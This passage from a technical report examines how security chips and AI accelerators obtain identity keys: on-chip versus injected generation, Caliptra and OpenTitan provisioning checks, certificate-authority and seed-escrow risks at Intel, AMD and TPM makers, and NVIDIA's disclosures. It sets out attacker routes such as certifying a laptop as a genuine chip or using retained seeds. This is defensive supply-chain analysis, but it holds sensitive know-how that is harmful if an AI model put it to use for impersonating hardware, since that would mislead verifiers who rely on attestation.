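4. The chip checks that *v* and *z* give the hash it received. If they do, it sets its private key to *d* = *v* + *w*, modulo *n*.

The two results match because *dG* = (*v* + *w*)*G* = *wG* + *vG*. For example, with an unrealistically small *n* of 23, *v* = 17 and *w* = 9 would add up to 26, which wraps around to a private key of 3.

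The order of the messages prevents cheating. To end up with a key *d* that its designer already has, a rigged chip would have to choose *w* = *d* − *v*, but it must send *wG* before it receives *v*. The HSM can't try different values of *v* to influence the resulting public key, because it commits to one before it receives *wG*. It also doesn't receive *w*, so it can't compute the private key of an honest chip with a good generator.

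The HSM then accepts a CSR only if the signature verifies with the public key the HSM computed. If the chip ignored *v* and used another key, the check fails. The factory should also scrap any chip that aborts partway instead of letting it try again, because a rigged chip could keep aborting until it got a key with a property its designer wanted.

If the chip's generator is weak, the protocol reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose *w* has only 32 bits of entropy. An outsider who has only the public key can no longer list the possible private keys, because *v* is unknown and fully random. But the HSM has *v*, and so does a tester that recorded the messages. Either can try all four billion values of *w* until one gives the point *wG*, then add *v* to get the private key. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues explain that no protocol can avoid this, because a device with no randomness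 of its own is completely predictable and an eavesdropper who has every message can replay the exchange. Their security guarantee for weak devices therefore assumes that nobody observes the initial setup, which in a factory means trusting the tester and the HSM's operator.

The protocol also covers only the creation of one key. A rigged chip could generate that key properly and later leak it through its signatures, by choosing the supposedly random *t* so that its designer can work out *t*. True2F therefore has the token and browser produce each signature together, and lets the browser check every further key that the token derives from the first. An authentication takes 57 milliseconds on the token instead of 23. Dauterman and colleagues do not claim protection against a chip that leaks secrets through its response times or a hidden radio, or reveals them when a thief sends it a special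 input.

Chips that recompute their keys from a UDS would need some changes. They could, for example, store *v* in the fuses and add it to the derived elliptic-curve key at every start. This would not work for Caliptra's ML-DSA keys, which are not simple numbers that can be added in this way and which neither protocol covers.

### Weak or rigged HSMs

Moving key generation to an HSM doesn't in principle remove any of these risks. An HSM can have a poor noise source, skip its tests or contain a designer's public key, and the statistical tests that miss a rigged chip also miss a rigged HSM. A fault in an HSM also affects every key it makes, possibly for several products, whereas the Taiwanese fault affected only some of the keys on some of the cards. But a design flaw in a chip's generator can be just as widespread, since every chip of that model has it.

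The HSM has some practical advantages against accidental faults. It can run for days before it makes its first device key, which avoids the startup problem that Linux had. Its operator can draw a billion test values from it and look for matches, which would probably expose a generator with up to about 57 bits of entropy, compared with about 37 bits for a million chips. The operator can also use ⊕ to combine random bits from two HSMs by different makers. The result stays unpredictable to outsiders if either machine works properly and the two don't influence each other. Replacing a bad HSM is also easier than making a new version of the chip.

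## Proving that an exported public key came from a genuine chip

A chip that has just generated its first key cannot prove that the key is its own. The CA receives a public key from the tester and cannot tell whether it came from the chip in the socket or from a laptop plugged into the tester. A dishonest test house employee can therefore get a laptop's key certified and use the laptop to pass as a genuine chip, without having a real chip's private key.

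With injection, the provisioner makes the key pair and so knows which public key to certify, but it still needs to know that the private key ended up in a genuine chip. If keys cross the test floor unencrypted, a dishonest tester can keep one for use on the laptop, along with its valid certificate. If the provisioner encrypts each key for a particular chip, it must first verify that the chip is genuine. Whether keys are injected or generated on the chip, the chip and the provisioner must already share a secret, or the provisioner has to trust the people and machines between them.

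### What a signed request proves

A device signs a certificate signing request (CSR) with the private key that matches the public key inside it. In CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra, the boot ROM signs each CSR and checks the signature before releasing the request. The certificate authority (CA) then checks the signature again, which prevents anyone from obtaining a certificate for a public key without having the private key.

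This doesn't stop the laptop, which can do the following:

1. It draws a random private key *d*′ and computes the public key *d*′*G*.
2. It fills in a CSR with *d*′*G* and a plausible serial number.
3. It signs the CSR with *d*′.
4. The tester sends this CSR to the CA.

The signature is valid because the laptop really does have *d*′. It tells the CA nothing about what kind of machine made the request.

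If the tester sends the laptop's CSR in place of the real chip's, the chip gets a certificate that doesn't match its key, and the buyer will probably notice. A careful attacker would instead send an extra CSR or use the serial number of a chip that failed its tests.

CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that Caliptra 1.0 alone did not stop someone between the chip and the certificate authority from submitting their own certificate signing request (CSR). It advises chip makers to examine every component that carries messages between the chip and the hardware security module. Caliptra 2.0 protects the CSR itself.

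### Caliptra's keyed checksum

The protection is an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with a particular secret key can compute or check:

tag = HMAC(*K*, message)

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* lists the key for this checksum among the additions in version 2.0. The boot ROM puts both CSRs into one message and computes a 64-byte checksum over everything that precedes the checksum. The HSM has the same key, recomputes the checksum and signs the certificates only if the two match. A tester that replaces the public key would also need a new checksum, which it can't compute without the checksum key.

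The reference fuse list in the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide has no entry for *K*, so the integrator probably builds it into the circuit. In that case, all chips of that design would share *K*. The integrator would have a copy, the foundry might be able to read it from the layout, and a laboratory that extracted it from one chip could forge requests for the whole design. Replacing *K* would require changing the circuit.

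When someone enables debugging, the hardware replaces *K* with a debug value, so the HSM should reject any request the chip makes in that state. CHIPS Alliance publishes the default debug value, a simple pattern of ones. If an engineer left that value in the HSM by mistake, anyone could make requests that the HSM would accept. A factory can test for this by sending the HSM a request with a tag computed from the debug value and confirming that the HSM rejects it.

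The message doesn't include a random challenge from the HSM, so the tester can submit the same request twice. An attacker gains little from this, since the second certificate is for the same genuine key, but duplicates complicate any later count of certificates.

### OpenTitan's wafer authentication secret

OpenTitan also uses a keyed tag. Its original specification leaves out how the chip and the provisioning appliance come to share the key, but a later guide, OpenTitan's *Provisioning System*, fills in much of the gap:

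1. At wafer test, the tester asks the appliance for a 256-bit wafer authentication secret and two 128-bit codes for unlocking the chip later. It passes all three to the chip.
2. At final test, the chip receives or generates its device secrets once it is in the production state.
3. The chip prepares the data for its certificates and authenticates it with a key derived from the wafer authentication secret.
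4. The tester forwards the result to the appliance, which checks it, signs the certificates and sends them back.

Test code in OpenTitan's *Software APIs* reads the secret from an isolated partition of the chip's flash memory. The guide doesn't specify whether each chip gets a different secret, but its diagram shows the tester reading the chip's identifier before requesting the secret, which would make that possible.

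In the original specification, the tag covers both the public key and the device identifier, which is unique to each chip according to OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*. A tester therefore can't reuse one chip's tag with another chip's identifier, and the appliance could refuse to issue a second certificate for the same identifier. The returned certificate also carries a tag, so the chip can reject a certificate that did not come from the appliance.

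OpenTitan assumes that the foundry and the test house won't collude against the authentication step, although it trusts neither with device secrets or signing keys. The wafer authentication secret passes through the wafer-test equipment, presumably in readable form because the chip is still blank, so the equipment's operator could record every secret. The test house controls the line on which chips request certificates, but it doesn't have the secrets. Together, the operator and the test house could enroll one laptop for each recorded secret, or more if the appliance accepted the same secret more than once.

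The assumption is easy to break by accident. If one contractor performs both wafer test and final test, it has both the secrets and the connection. The wafer-test equipment also communicates with an appliance, so that appliance should reject certificate requests from the wafer-test site. According to the specification, the designers considered "some mitigations" against collusion, but it doesn't describe them.

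### What a leaked authentication secret allows

The specification edited by Palmer relies instead on a trusted facility with a secure channel to the chip, and doesn't prescribe a keyed tag. Guards and a private network can keep outsiders away from the channel, but they don't protect against the company that runs the facility. A keyed tag helps because someone with access to the tester also needs the authentication secret to enroll a false key.

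| Protection | Who has the secret | What an attacker can do if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's CSR key | The chip, the HSM and probably the integrator; perhaps the foundry | Enroll false keys for that chip design, with access to the HSM |
| OpenTitan's wafer authentication secret | The chip and the appliance; the wafer-test equipment, at least briefly | Enroll false keys with the leaked secrets, with access to the appliance |
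| Trusted facility alone | There is no secret | Enroll false keys from any machine that can take the tester's place |

With on-chip generation, none of these failures reveals the private key of an existing chip. The chip generates its device secret separately, so knowing the authentication secret doesn't help anyone compute the device secret. The maker can revoke the false certificates, if it can identify them, and the genuine chips keep their keys. With OpenTitan's form of injection, a leak is more serious, because a forged tag would also expose new device secrets.

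### What the certificate authority can do

Anyone who controls the CA's signing key can bypass these checks and certify a key from a laptop, without an authentication tag or any chip's private key. This is true whether the maker injects keys or generates them on the chip. The CA's operator can do this, as can an intruder who can use its HSM or anyone who can order the operator to sign.

On-chip generation still prevents the CA from copying a particular chip's key. A buyer who has recorded the public keys of its own chips can therefore detect an impostor with a new key. But a verifier that accepts every certificate from a given maker will accept the impostor.

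The signing key is often kept close to the factory floor. In the OpenTitan flow, the appliance can sign with the designer's intermediate certificate authority (CA) key inside the test house. NVIDIA describes three levels of CA for the TPMs, a type of security chip, in its switch trays: a root CA, an intermediate CA at headquarters, and CAs for the manufacturing facilities, which certify the devices. If one facility's key leaks, NVIDIA can revoke that CA without affecting the other sites, but genuine devices from the affected site would need new certificates.

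A maker can also require more than a valid certificate. In Apple devices, a part of the processor called the Secure Enclave generates an identity key, and the factory collects the public half. During activation, Apple uses the public half to check that the device's Secure Enclave has the private half. Before issuing a later attestation, Apple looks up the device's activation record and then its manufacturing record, and refuses if either is missing. Someone who stole the CA key would therefore also have to insert false records. These checks don't constrain Apple, which controls both the certificates and the records.

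### Counting certificates and publishing them

False enrollments leave a surplus of certificates, so an auditor can compare the number of certificates with the number of chips. Palmer provides for both counts. Suppose that a factory tests 100,000 chips and scraps 1,500 of them, 400 after certification. With one certificate per chip, the CA should have signed

98,500 + 400 = 98,900

certificates. If the HSM's counter shows 98,912, somebody has to explain the other 12. A Caliptra chip has two certificates, one for each type of key, so the expected number would be 197,800.

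Some of the 12 may be harmless, for example if the tester repeated a request after a network fault. The auditor should therefore count distinct public keys as well as signatures.

The totals can match even if a certified key didn't come from a genuine chip. A dishonest test house could scrap a chip before certification, enroll a laptop under the chip's identifier, and report that the chip failed after certification. Revoking the certificates of all scrapped chips defeats this attack, provided verifiers check for revocation. Counting also fails if somebody copies the CA's key out of the HSM, because the HSM's counter doesn't record signatures made elsewhere.

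A public log would address some of this if verifiers rejected every certificate that wasn't in it, because a thief or a dishonest CA would have to publish each false certificate to use it. This works fairly well for websites because the owner of a domain can look for certificates that it didn't request. For chips, the maker can compare the log with its production records, and a buyer can look for a second certificate with the serial number of a chip it owns. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a new serial number in the log belongs to a real chip, so they couldn't easily recognize one that the maker had invented. A public log would also show competitors how many chips the maker produces, which may be a reason to keep it private. OpenTitan's device registry has the more limited purpose of giving owners the certificates and the revocation lists.

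### Certificates from the buyer

A large buyer can operate its own CA and certify the chips when they arrive. A draft specification from the Open Compute Project, with contributors from AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Broadcom, gives several reasons for doing so. A data center with chips from many makers can check them all against one root key. The buyer can also keep relying on the certificates it has already issued to its chips, even if someone later steals a maker's CA key.

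The buyer still has to establish in January that the chips are genuine. The existing command for requesting a CSR from an installed component has the same weakness as in the factory, because only the key inside the CSR signs it. But the chip now has a certified identity, so it can vouch for another key. The draft defines an "envelope-signed" CSR:

1. The buyer sends the chip a random 32-byte number and specifies which of the chip's keys it wants to certify.
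2. The chip puts the CSR for that key into a message with the random number and a list of what the key depends on, such as the chip's firmware.
3. The chip signs the message with an attestation key and attaches the certificates that connect this key to the maker's CA.
4. The buyer checks the certificates, the signature and the random number, then issues its own certificate.

The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer. Some chips can't sign a CSR with every key they have, so the draft allows the inner signature to be all zeros. The buyer then relies on the outer signature alone.

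This procedure can't authenticate a chip's first key, because the outer signature depends on that key. If the maker's CA has already certified a laptop, the laptop can produce a valid envelope. The draft notes that buyers may be able to use other evidence of authenticity. The most obvious is physical, since staff can install a chip in a server themselves and then certify it over a direct connection, which a laptop elsewhere can't imitate.

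Buyers also take on some of the maker's work. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* expects an owner with its own CA to keep a record matching its certificates to the designer's, so that it can act when the designer revokes one. Palmer warns that if a chip lacks the storage for both sets of certificates and the owner replaces the originals, the chip must go back to the provisioner before anyone can securely restore its initial state.

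A chip vendor can leave certification entirely to the chips' owner. *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem* (Trippel, Munjal and colleagues) describes a vendor that builds chips for a particular owner, collects their certificate signing requests (CSRs) during test and sends them securely to the owner. The chips ship without identity certificates, and the owner certifies them on arrival. No vendor certificate authority can certify an impostor chip, but anyone who can add a CSR to the vendor's list might get the owner to certify one. The owner should therefore compare the list with the chips it receives.

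A buyer's CA can certify a fake chip just as a maker's can. A data center operator could use its own key to certify a laptop as a genuine chip, so its certificates are good evidence for the operator but weak evidence for a customer who rents the machines and wants to check up on the operator. The Open Compute Project draft lets one chip hold certificates from several CAs and lets a verifier choose which one the chip uses. A tenant could ask for the chain that leads to the maker, or issue its own certificate for the chip when the lease begins.

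## Seeds held by two parties and secrets added by the owner

If a chip computes its key pair from an injected seed, anyone who kept a copy of the seed can compute the same private key. Checks on the exported public key would not reveal this, because the key belongs to a genuine chip.

In simplified form, the calculation is

*d* = derive(seed, label) mod *n*
public key = *dG*

The label is public and specifies the kind of key. In a toy example, *n* is 23 and the function squares the seed and adds the label. The table shows two runs with a seed of 9 and a label of 4.

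| Step | In the chip | At the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Get the seed | Reads 9 from the fuses | Reads 9 from its records |
| Compute *d* | 81 + 4 = 85, remainder 16 | 81 + 4 = 85, remainder 16 |
| Compute the public key | 16*G* | 16*G*, which goes to the CA |
| Afterwards | Keeps the seed | Destroys the seed and *d*, or keeps them |

A real function is infeasible to reverse, so nobody can work back from the key to the seed.

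This design is attractive because the maker's calculation doesn't involve the chip. Richardson notes that the maker can do it offline, even in another country, either in batches before production or when a device first requests its certificate. A million 256-bit seeds take up only 32 MB. But the chips tend to cost more because their supplier has to run a more secure factory.

The maker needs the seed only until it has computed the public key. It can then destroy the seed and have the public key certified months later. A maker has a reason to keep the seed if it expects to certify more keys derived from it, as can happen with security modules that have several keys and processors whose keys change with their firmware.

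### Trusted platform modules

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a standard security component for computers, either a separate chip or part of the processor's firmware. Its identity key is called the endorsement key. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0* (2024), a draft from the industry body that defines TPMs, allows either the TPM to generate the seed for this key internally or the manufacturer to generate and inject it.

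The TPM derives its endorsement key from the seed and a template, which is a public list of settings such as the algorithm and the permitted uses. Standard templates exist for several sizes of RSA and elliptic-curve keys, so one seed can produce several key pairs. In the toy example, changing the label from 4 to 5 changes the private key from 16 to 17.

According to Richardson, manufacturers can use the shared-seed method to certify endorsement keys by computing the public keys on their own servers, away from the test line. A manufacturer that keeps the seed can also certify a new kind of key years later without contacting the TPM, for example if customers start to require a larger elliptic curve. Without the seed, the TPM would have to compute the new public key and send it to the manufacturer.

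A certificate that arrives after manufacture doesn't by itself show that anyone kept the seed. According to an answer on Microsoft's support site, computers with Intel's firmware TPM download their endorsement certificate from Intel and store it. Intel could provide this service with only a list of public keys from the factory. Newer Intel processors don't need the download, because a small CA inside the processor certifies the endorsement key.

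A buyer can check whether a TPM generated its own seed by reading an attribute that every TPM has and that the Trusted Computing Group requires manufacturers to set correctly. But the attribute doesn't show whether the manufacturer kept a copy of an injected seed, and the buyer has to trust the TPM to report it accurately. The certificate can contain similar information, in a field with values such as "internal" and "injected", but the 2024 draft advises against including the group of fields that contains it. The Trusted Computing Group published a newer version in March 2026.

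Some TPMs can also replace their seed with a new random one, which makes any outside copy of the old seed useless. Replacing the seed also invalidates every certificate for the old keys, so the TPM needs new certificates. The computer's manufacturer controls the replacement command and can disable it. The Trusted Computing Group requires a permanent seed in TPMs for servers and network equipment, because the device's identity depends on the endorsement key. A server's owner therefore can't normally replace the seed.

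### Intel's two root keys

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) let a program run in an enclave, an area of memory that the operating system can't read. A processor with SGX contains two root secrets, which Intel treats in opposite ways. Intel described the system in a 2016 white paper on provisioning. Firmware Security's *Intel SGX* (2016), which reported the white paper's publication, quotes Intel as saying that an earlier paper had not covered how the attestation key reaches the processor.

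Intel makes the root provisioning key, *P*, in an HSM. The factory writes it into the processor's fuses, and Intel keeps a copy. The root seal key, *S*, comes into being during production, and Intel says that it erases this key from its systems. The processor derives working keys from them, roughly as follows:

provisioning key = derive(*P*, firmware version, …)
seal key = derive(*S*, program identity, …)

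The dots stand for further inputs.

The provisioning key proves to Intel that a processor is genuine. In the original form of SGX attestation, the processor used it like this:

1. The processor derived the provisioning key for its current firmware.
2. It contacted Intel's provisioning service and proved that it had the key. Intel could check the proof because it had *P*.
3. The processor and the service ran a protocol that gave the processor a private attestation key without revealing that key to Intel.
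4. The processor encrypted the attestation key for storage, with another key that it derived from its root secrets.

An enclave uses the seal key to encrypt data before storing it on disk, so that only the same program on the same processor can decrypt it later. Nobody outside the processor needs this key, and a copy at Intel would only endanger customers' data.

Intel keeps *P* because its service has to recognize each processor, even after a firmware update changes the provisioning key. Keeping *P* is convenient, but it isn't the only way to recognize a device. Google, for example, recognizes Android phones from their public keys alone.

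In the original scheme, Intel could use *P* to pose as a processor and obtain a new attestation key, but it could not recompute the key the real processor already had. The newer scheme seems to give Intel more power. The processor has a signing key called the provisioning certification key, and Intel runs a service that returns the certificate for a given processor and firmware level. For servers with several processors, Intel's registration service can store the platform's root keys and later derive the public halves of the certification keys from them. Intel can presumably derive the private halves too, because an elliptic-curve public key is normally computed from the private one.

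An impostor with the root keys can sign under exactly the public key that a customer has on record. Intel, as the CA, could also certify a fake processor without any of these secrets, but that fake would have a new public key. The database is also a second target for thieves, who could use it to impersonate existing processors without obtaining the CA's signing key.

No outsider can check that Intel has erased the root seal keys. On Intel's support forum, a user called essencejay asked how the key could be private if Intel itself manufactures the processor. The reply confirmed that Intel manufactures the processor and only repeated the claim that it doesn't keep the key. That claim may well be true, and Intel has no obvious use for a copy. A chance discovery like the one in Estonia couldn't expose a retained copy either, because a seal key is symmetric and has no public half to compare.

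In 2024 a security researcher claimed to have extracted SGX root keys from an Intel processor. Intel replied that the extraction required physical access to a machine that lacked fixes for known flaws. The dispute concerned reading keys out of a chip, so it is not evidence about whether Intel's own copies still exist.

### AMD's endorsement keys

SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD's server processors, encrypts the memory of a rented virtual machine so that the cloud operator can't read it. The processor signs attestation reports with a versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK), which depends on both the chip and its firmware version. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, only the secrets fused into a chip can produce its VCEKs, but AMD's rules for issuing certificates suggest that this account is incomplete.

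Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the key depends on the firmware in AMD's Milan processors. The chip starts from a root seed and hashes it repeatedly:

*s*₂₅₅ = root seed
*s*₂₅₄ = hash(*s*₂₅₅)
*s*₂₅₃ = hash(*s*₂₅₄), and so on

Firmware with security version 4 receives *s*₄, which is 251 hashes from the root seed, and version 3 receives *s*₃. Since *s*₃ = hash(*s*₄), version 4 can compute *s*₃, but version 3 can't compute *s*₄ without reversing the hash. An attacker who takes over old, flawed firmware therefore can't sign as the repaired version. The chip repeats the procedure for the other pieces of firmware, each with its own version number, and turns the final result into an elliptic-curve key.

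Every firmware update therefore changes the chip's key pair, and the new public key needs a certificate. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes how to get one. The customer sends AMD's key distribution system the product name, the chip's hardware identifier and the version numbers, but no certificate signing request or public key. AMD's system, which consists of HSMs and supporting servers, generates the certificate on request and doesn't store it. Customers may request certificates for versions higher than any AMD has released, so that they have them before an update.

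AMD does not disclose where the public key in the certificate comes from. There seem to be three possibilities.

AMD could have recorded all the public keys at the factory. For a Milan chip, three of the version numbers can be anything from 0 to 127 and the fourth anything from 0 to 255, which gives

128³ × 256 = 536,870,912

possible combinations. At 96 bytes per public key, the list would take up about 52 GB per chip, or 52 petabytes for a million chips. The newer Turin processors have a fifth version number, which raises the total to about 69 billion keys and 6.6 terabytes per chip. Nobody would build the system this way.

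AMD could conceivably have recorded a shorter list. Its specification also has a rule that the server rejects version numbers above the latest release, which is hard to reconcile with the promise of certificates for future versions. If the server enforced that rule, AMD could have recorded keys for only the first 20 values of each number, for example. That would be 160,000 keys, or 15 MB per Milan chip. But AMD would have had to guess, when it made the chip, how many updates it would ever release.

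The chain that Shen and Qin describe hashes the secret itself, so there is no known way for AMD to compute each new public key from an older one using only public information. Some other designs allow this. If the private key for version *v* were *d* + hash(*v*), for example, AMD could compute the matching public key, *dG* + hash(*v*)*G*, from the public key *dG* alone.

The remaining explanation is that AMD keeps a secret for each chip and runs the same derivation as the chip. This is an inference, since AMD's specification doesn't mention stored chip secrets, but it fits the evidence much better than the alternatives. Instead of the root seed, AMD could store a value from further down the chain, such as *s*₁₂₇ for the first version number, and still compute every key it certifies. Either secret would let AMD sign as any of these chips at any certifiable version.

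AMD is more open about a second key, the versioned loaded endorsement key, which a cloud provider can load into its processors in place of the VCEK. The confidential-computing vendor enclaive explains that this key comes from a seed, and that AMD's key service maintains a separate one for each provider. AMD lets enrolled providers request both certificates and "hash sticks", the chained secrets from which a processor derives the key, so the design includes a shared secret.

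A maker can certify keys for later firmware without holding chip secrets. The Trusted Computing Group describes a TPM whose boot loader contains a small certificate authority. The boot loader measures the new firmware, derives a key that depends on the measurement, and signs a certificate for that key. The maker certifies only the boot loader's signing key, once, and never has to see a seed. The drawback is that these certificates depend on a signing key inside each chip, which the boot loader has to keep from the firmware it launches. AMD's approach gives customers a shorter certificate chain and lets them collect certificates in advance.

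Whoever has the root seed can forge reports for every firmware version, so how well the chip protects it also matters. Shen and Qin note that AMD publishes nothing about how this protection works. They showed that someone who controls a Milan server's software could extract the root seed without opening the machine, and they reported their findings to AMD in January and April 2026.

Recovery from such a leak would be awkward. VCEK certificates are valid for seven years, and all of them have the serial number zero. Ordinary revocation lists identify certificates by their issuer and serial number, so they can't distinguish one chip's certificates from another's. AMD could refuse to issue new certificates for the chip, but verifiers would have to block its hardware identifier themselves to stop someone from using the old ones.

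### Adding a secret after delivery

An owner who can't verify that the maker deleted a seed can try to ensure that the seed alone is not enough. Caliptra, the open-source security block, lets the owner add a 256-bit secret called field entropy after the chip leaves the factory. CHIPS Alliance intends this secret as a hedge in case the UDS is disclosed in the supply chain.

Caliptra computes a value *C* from the UDS and derives its initial identity key from *C*. With field entropy *E* in the fuses, it goes one step further:

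*C*₂ = derive(*C*, *E*)
local identity key pair = generate(*C*₂)

The provisioner may have the UDS, and therefore *C*, but it can't compute *C*₂ without *E*. Adding field entropy leaves the initial identity unchanged, so the maker's certificate for it remains valid, whereas replacing a TPM's seed invalidates the certificate for its original identity.

The owner then has to enroll the new key:

1. Staff connect to the chip, write *E* into its fuses and restart it.
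2. The chip derives the local identity key and signs a certificate for it with its initial identity key.
3. The owner checks that certificate and the maker's certificate behind it.
4. The owner records the local public key or certifies it with its own CA, and from then on accepts only that key from this chip.

The table shows how useful different copies are after enrollment. "UDS" here means the usable value, so someone who copied only the seed from the fuses would also need the obfuscation key to obtain it.

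| What somebody has | Initial identity key | Local identity key |
|---|---|---|
| UDS, from the factory | Can compute it | Cannot compute it |
| *E*, from the owner's site | Cannot compute it | Cannot compute it |
| Both | Can compute it | Can compute it |
| The maker's CA key | Cannot compute it, but can certify a false one | Cannot compute it, and the owner no longer accepts a false one |
| Everything in the chip, after a physical attack | Can compute it | Can compute it |

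An attacker can therefore no longer impersonate the chip to its owner with only a log that a tester recorded years earlier. The attacker needs secrets from both the factory and the data center, which different companies usually run. The protection is weaker if one company has access to both. For example, a server manufacturer that injected the UDS might also write the software that the owner uses to install *E*.

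The remaining weak point is enrollment. In step 2, the owner relies on a signature by the initial identity key to decide which key to trust, and anyone with a copy of the UDS can produce that signature. Someone with a copy could intercept the connection, generate a local key on a laptop and sign a certificate for it, and the owner would enroll the laptop instead of the chip.

This attack is much harder than using an old log. The attacker has to be on the connection during enrollment and stay there afterward, because the real chip will fail the first check the owner makes directly. As with buyer-issued certificates, enrolling each chip over a direct connection removes most of the opportunity.

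If the chip draws *E* from a weak generator, somebody with the UDS can find *E* by trying the possible values against the public key. An owner who doubts the chip's generator can generate *E* in its own HSM. This leaves a copy of *E* outside the chip, but the copy is useless without the UDS. The joint generation protocol for login tokens would avoid relying on either source alone, but Caliptra doesn't use it.

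Field entropy helps only verifiers that require the enrolled key. Anyone who has the UDS can still sign with the initial identity key, and a verifier that accepts any certificate chain leading to the maker will accept that signature. A cloud customer who checks a rented server against the maker's root key therefore gains nothing from the operator's field entropy.

Resale brings back a smaller version of the problem, because the previous owner may have kept *E*. The fuses can't be erased and rewritten, so the new owner needs unused fuses for another secret and has to enroll the chip again.

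## What makers of AI accelerators disclose about their device keys

One sentence in the NVIDIA white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) comes close to explaining how an identity key gets into an AI accelerator. According to the paper, each H100, a data center accelerator, has its own private key in its fuses. NVIDIA keeps the public key, but "all copies of these private keys are destroyed" during manufacturing.

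This implies that copies existed, but not where. At least three procedures would fit:

1. An HSM generated the key pair, a tester wrote the private key into the fuses, and the factory deleted the copies outside the chip.
2. The chip generated the key pair and passed the private key to a tester, which wrote the fuses and deleted its copy.
3. The chip generated the key pair and wrote the fuses itself, and the "copies" were temporary values in its own memory.

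Injection from an HSM seems most likely, because a company that generated its keys on the chip would probably advertise that and would have little reason to mention copies. But Nertney's wording is too imprecise to settle the question. For example, the same paragraph describes the H100's own key pair as signing the chip's identity certificate, which would make the certificate useless as proof of origin. Nertney also doesn't say who generated the keys, who destroyed the copies or whether anyone checked.

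Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University have studied the H100 from the outside. Citing NVIDIA's patents, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) says that the identity key goes into the fuses during silicon manufacturing. A follow-up, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), gives the same account. Both papers report that an NVIDIA CA signs the identity certificate, but neither says who generates the key. The experiments could not have shown this, because the researchers intercepted certificates, reports and other traffic from a finished GPU, which sends the same messages wherever its key came from. They also couldn't establish which of the GPU's security processors produces its attestation reports, because NVIDIA's patents and an NVIDIA talk name different ones.

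NVIDIA's later publications contain less detail. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), an updated edition of the white paper, mentions only a "key fused onto the GPU". It omits the sentence about destroyed copies, but also the whole attestation section that contained it, so the omission is weak evidence of any change in the factory. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the private key in Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, as fused during manufacturing and "never exposed to software, firmware, or the host system". That description covers the GPU in a customer's server, but not any HSM or tester that had the key beforehand.

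None of these publications states where the keys originate. NVIDIA runs a public site for its device certificates, with a section for certificate policies. Rules on who may generate and keep device keys usually appear in a CA's policy, as in the smart-home standard Matter, so a buyer could check that section first and then ask NVIDIA.

### Certificate chains and other NVIDIA products

NVIDIA is more open about its certificates. An H100's certificate chain contains five certificates: a root certificate, one for the GPU model, one for the provisioner, one for the individual GPU and one for its current attestation key. The GPU supplies the last two and the driver supplies the others. According to Gu and colleagues, the verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy so that a malicious driver can't substitute a false chain.

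NVIDIA has CAs at each manufacturing facility for the TPMs in its switch trays. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* lists four issuing CAs for the VR NVL system's trays, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17. The gaps in the numbering may mean that there are other CAs, or that NVIDIA numbers them by site. The list doesn't match CAs to facilities, so if NVIDIA announced a break-in at one factory, a buyer could read the issuing CA's name from each tray's certificate but would need NVIDIA to say which names were affected. The list also identifies only who can certify a key, and someone else may have generated the key.

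NVIDIA's firmest statement on key secrecy concerns the switch system for its GB200 racks. NVIDIA says that the system's private keys "are only known to and accessible by the attesting entities themselves", meaning the security components that sign the reports. If that is true, nobody has an archive of these keys today. But the statement would still be true if a factory had generated the keys and then deleted its copies.

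NVIDIA may also be unable to vouch for every key in the system. The system includes a TPM, and NVIDIA derives the TPM's signing key from the TPM's endorsement hierarchy, the family of keys that a TPM computes from its endorsement seed. The TPM's manufacturer certifies the endorsement key. If that manufacturer injected the seed and kept a copy, it could probably compute the signing key without NVIDIA's knowledge.

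Other keys are in external roots of trust, which are separate security controllers on the board. On H100 boards that have one, Gu and colleagues identify it as a Microchip part. A buyer may therefore have to ask several companies to learn the origin of every key in a rack.

BlueField-3, NVIDIA's network processor, has a chain of six certificates. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains that the first three come with the firmware image. NVIDIA adds the fourth during production and stores it in write-protected memory. The chip generates the last two at each start, and they contain hashes of its hardware configuration and firmware. The document does not describe where the permanent private key comes from.

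| Product | NVIDIA's statement | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Private key in the fuses; all copies destroyed during manufacturing | Who generated the key, and where the copies were |
| Blackwell GPUs | Private key fused during manufacturing; never exposed to software, firmware or the host | Whether factory equipment had it first |
| GB200 switch system | Keys known only to the components that sign with them | Whether anyone had them earlier, and who generated the TPM's seed |
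| BlueField-3 | Fourth certificate added during production | Where the matching private key came from |

NVIDIA publishes a detailed procedure for writing encrypted fuse data into its Jetson modules, so it clearly has experience with injection. Jetson customers need these instructions because they program many of the fuses themselves. The procedure is not evidence of how NVIDIA programs its data center GPUs.

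### The Open Compute statement and other makers

The specification that Palmer edited could lead to a clear answer, because it requires the manufacturer or provisioner to provide a statement of conformance describing which of the permitted choices it made, including where the chip's UDS and identity key come from. The provisioner must also state the minimum strength of its keys and how long they remain in use.

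The clause doesn't specify who should receive the statement or require publication, so a maker could comply by sending it to a large cloud customer under a confidentiality agreement. None of the NVIDIA publications above includes such a statement. A buyer with enough influence could make the statement a condition of purchase, and should also ask about deletion and backups, which can't be inferred from the choice of method.

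The specification's contributors include engineers from Google, Intel, Microsoft and Facebook, which all design AI accelerators. These companies would be natural ones to ask, although helping to write a specification doesn't oblige a company to follow it.

Caliptra could make it easier to check some of these makers' designs, but the commitments from Google, Microsoft and AMD cover broad categories of chips and don't identify any particular accelerator. Even an accelerator confirmed to use Caliptra could have a seed from an HSM. There is evidence that Intel and AMD hold secrets for some of their processors, but they may use different procedures for their accelerators.

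### What a copied accelerator key would allow

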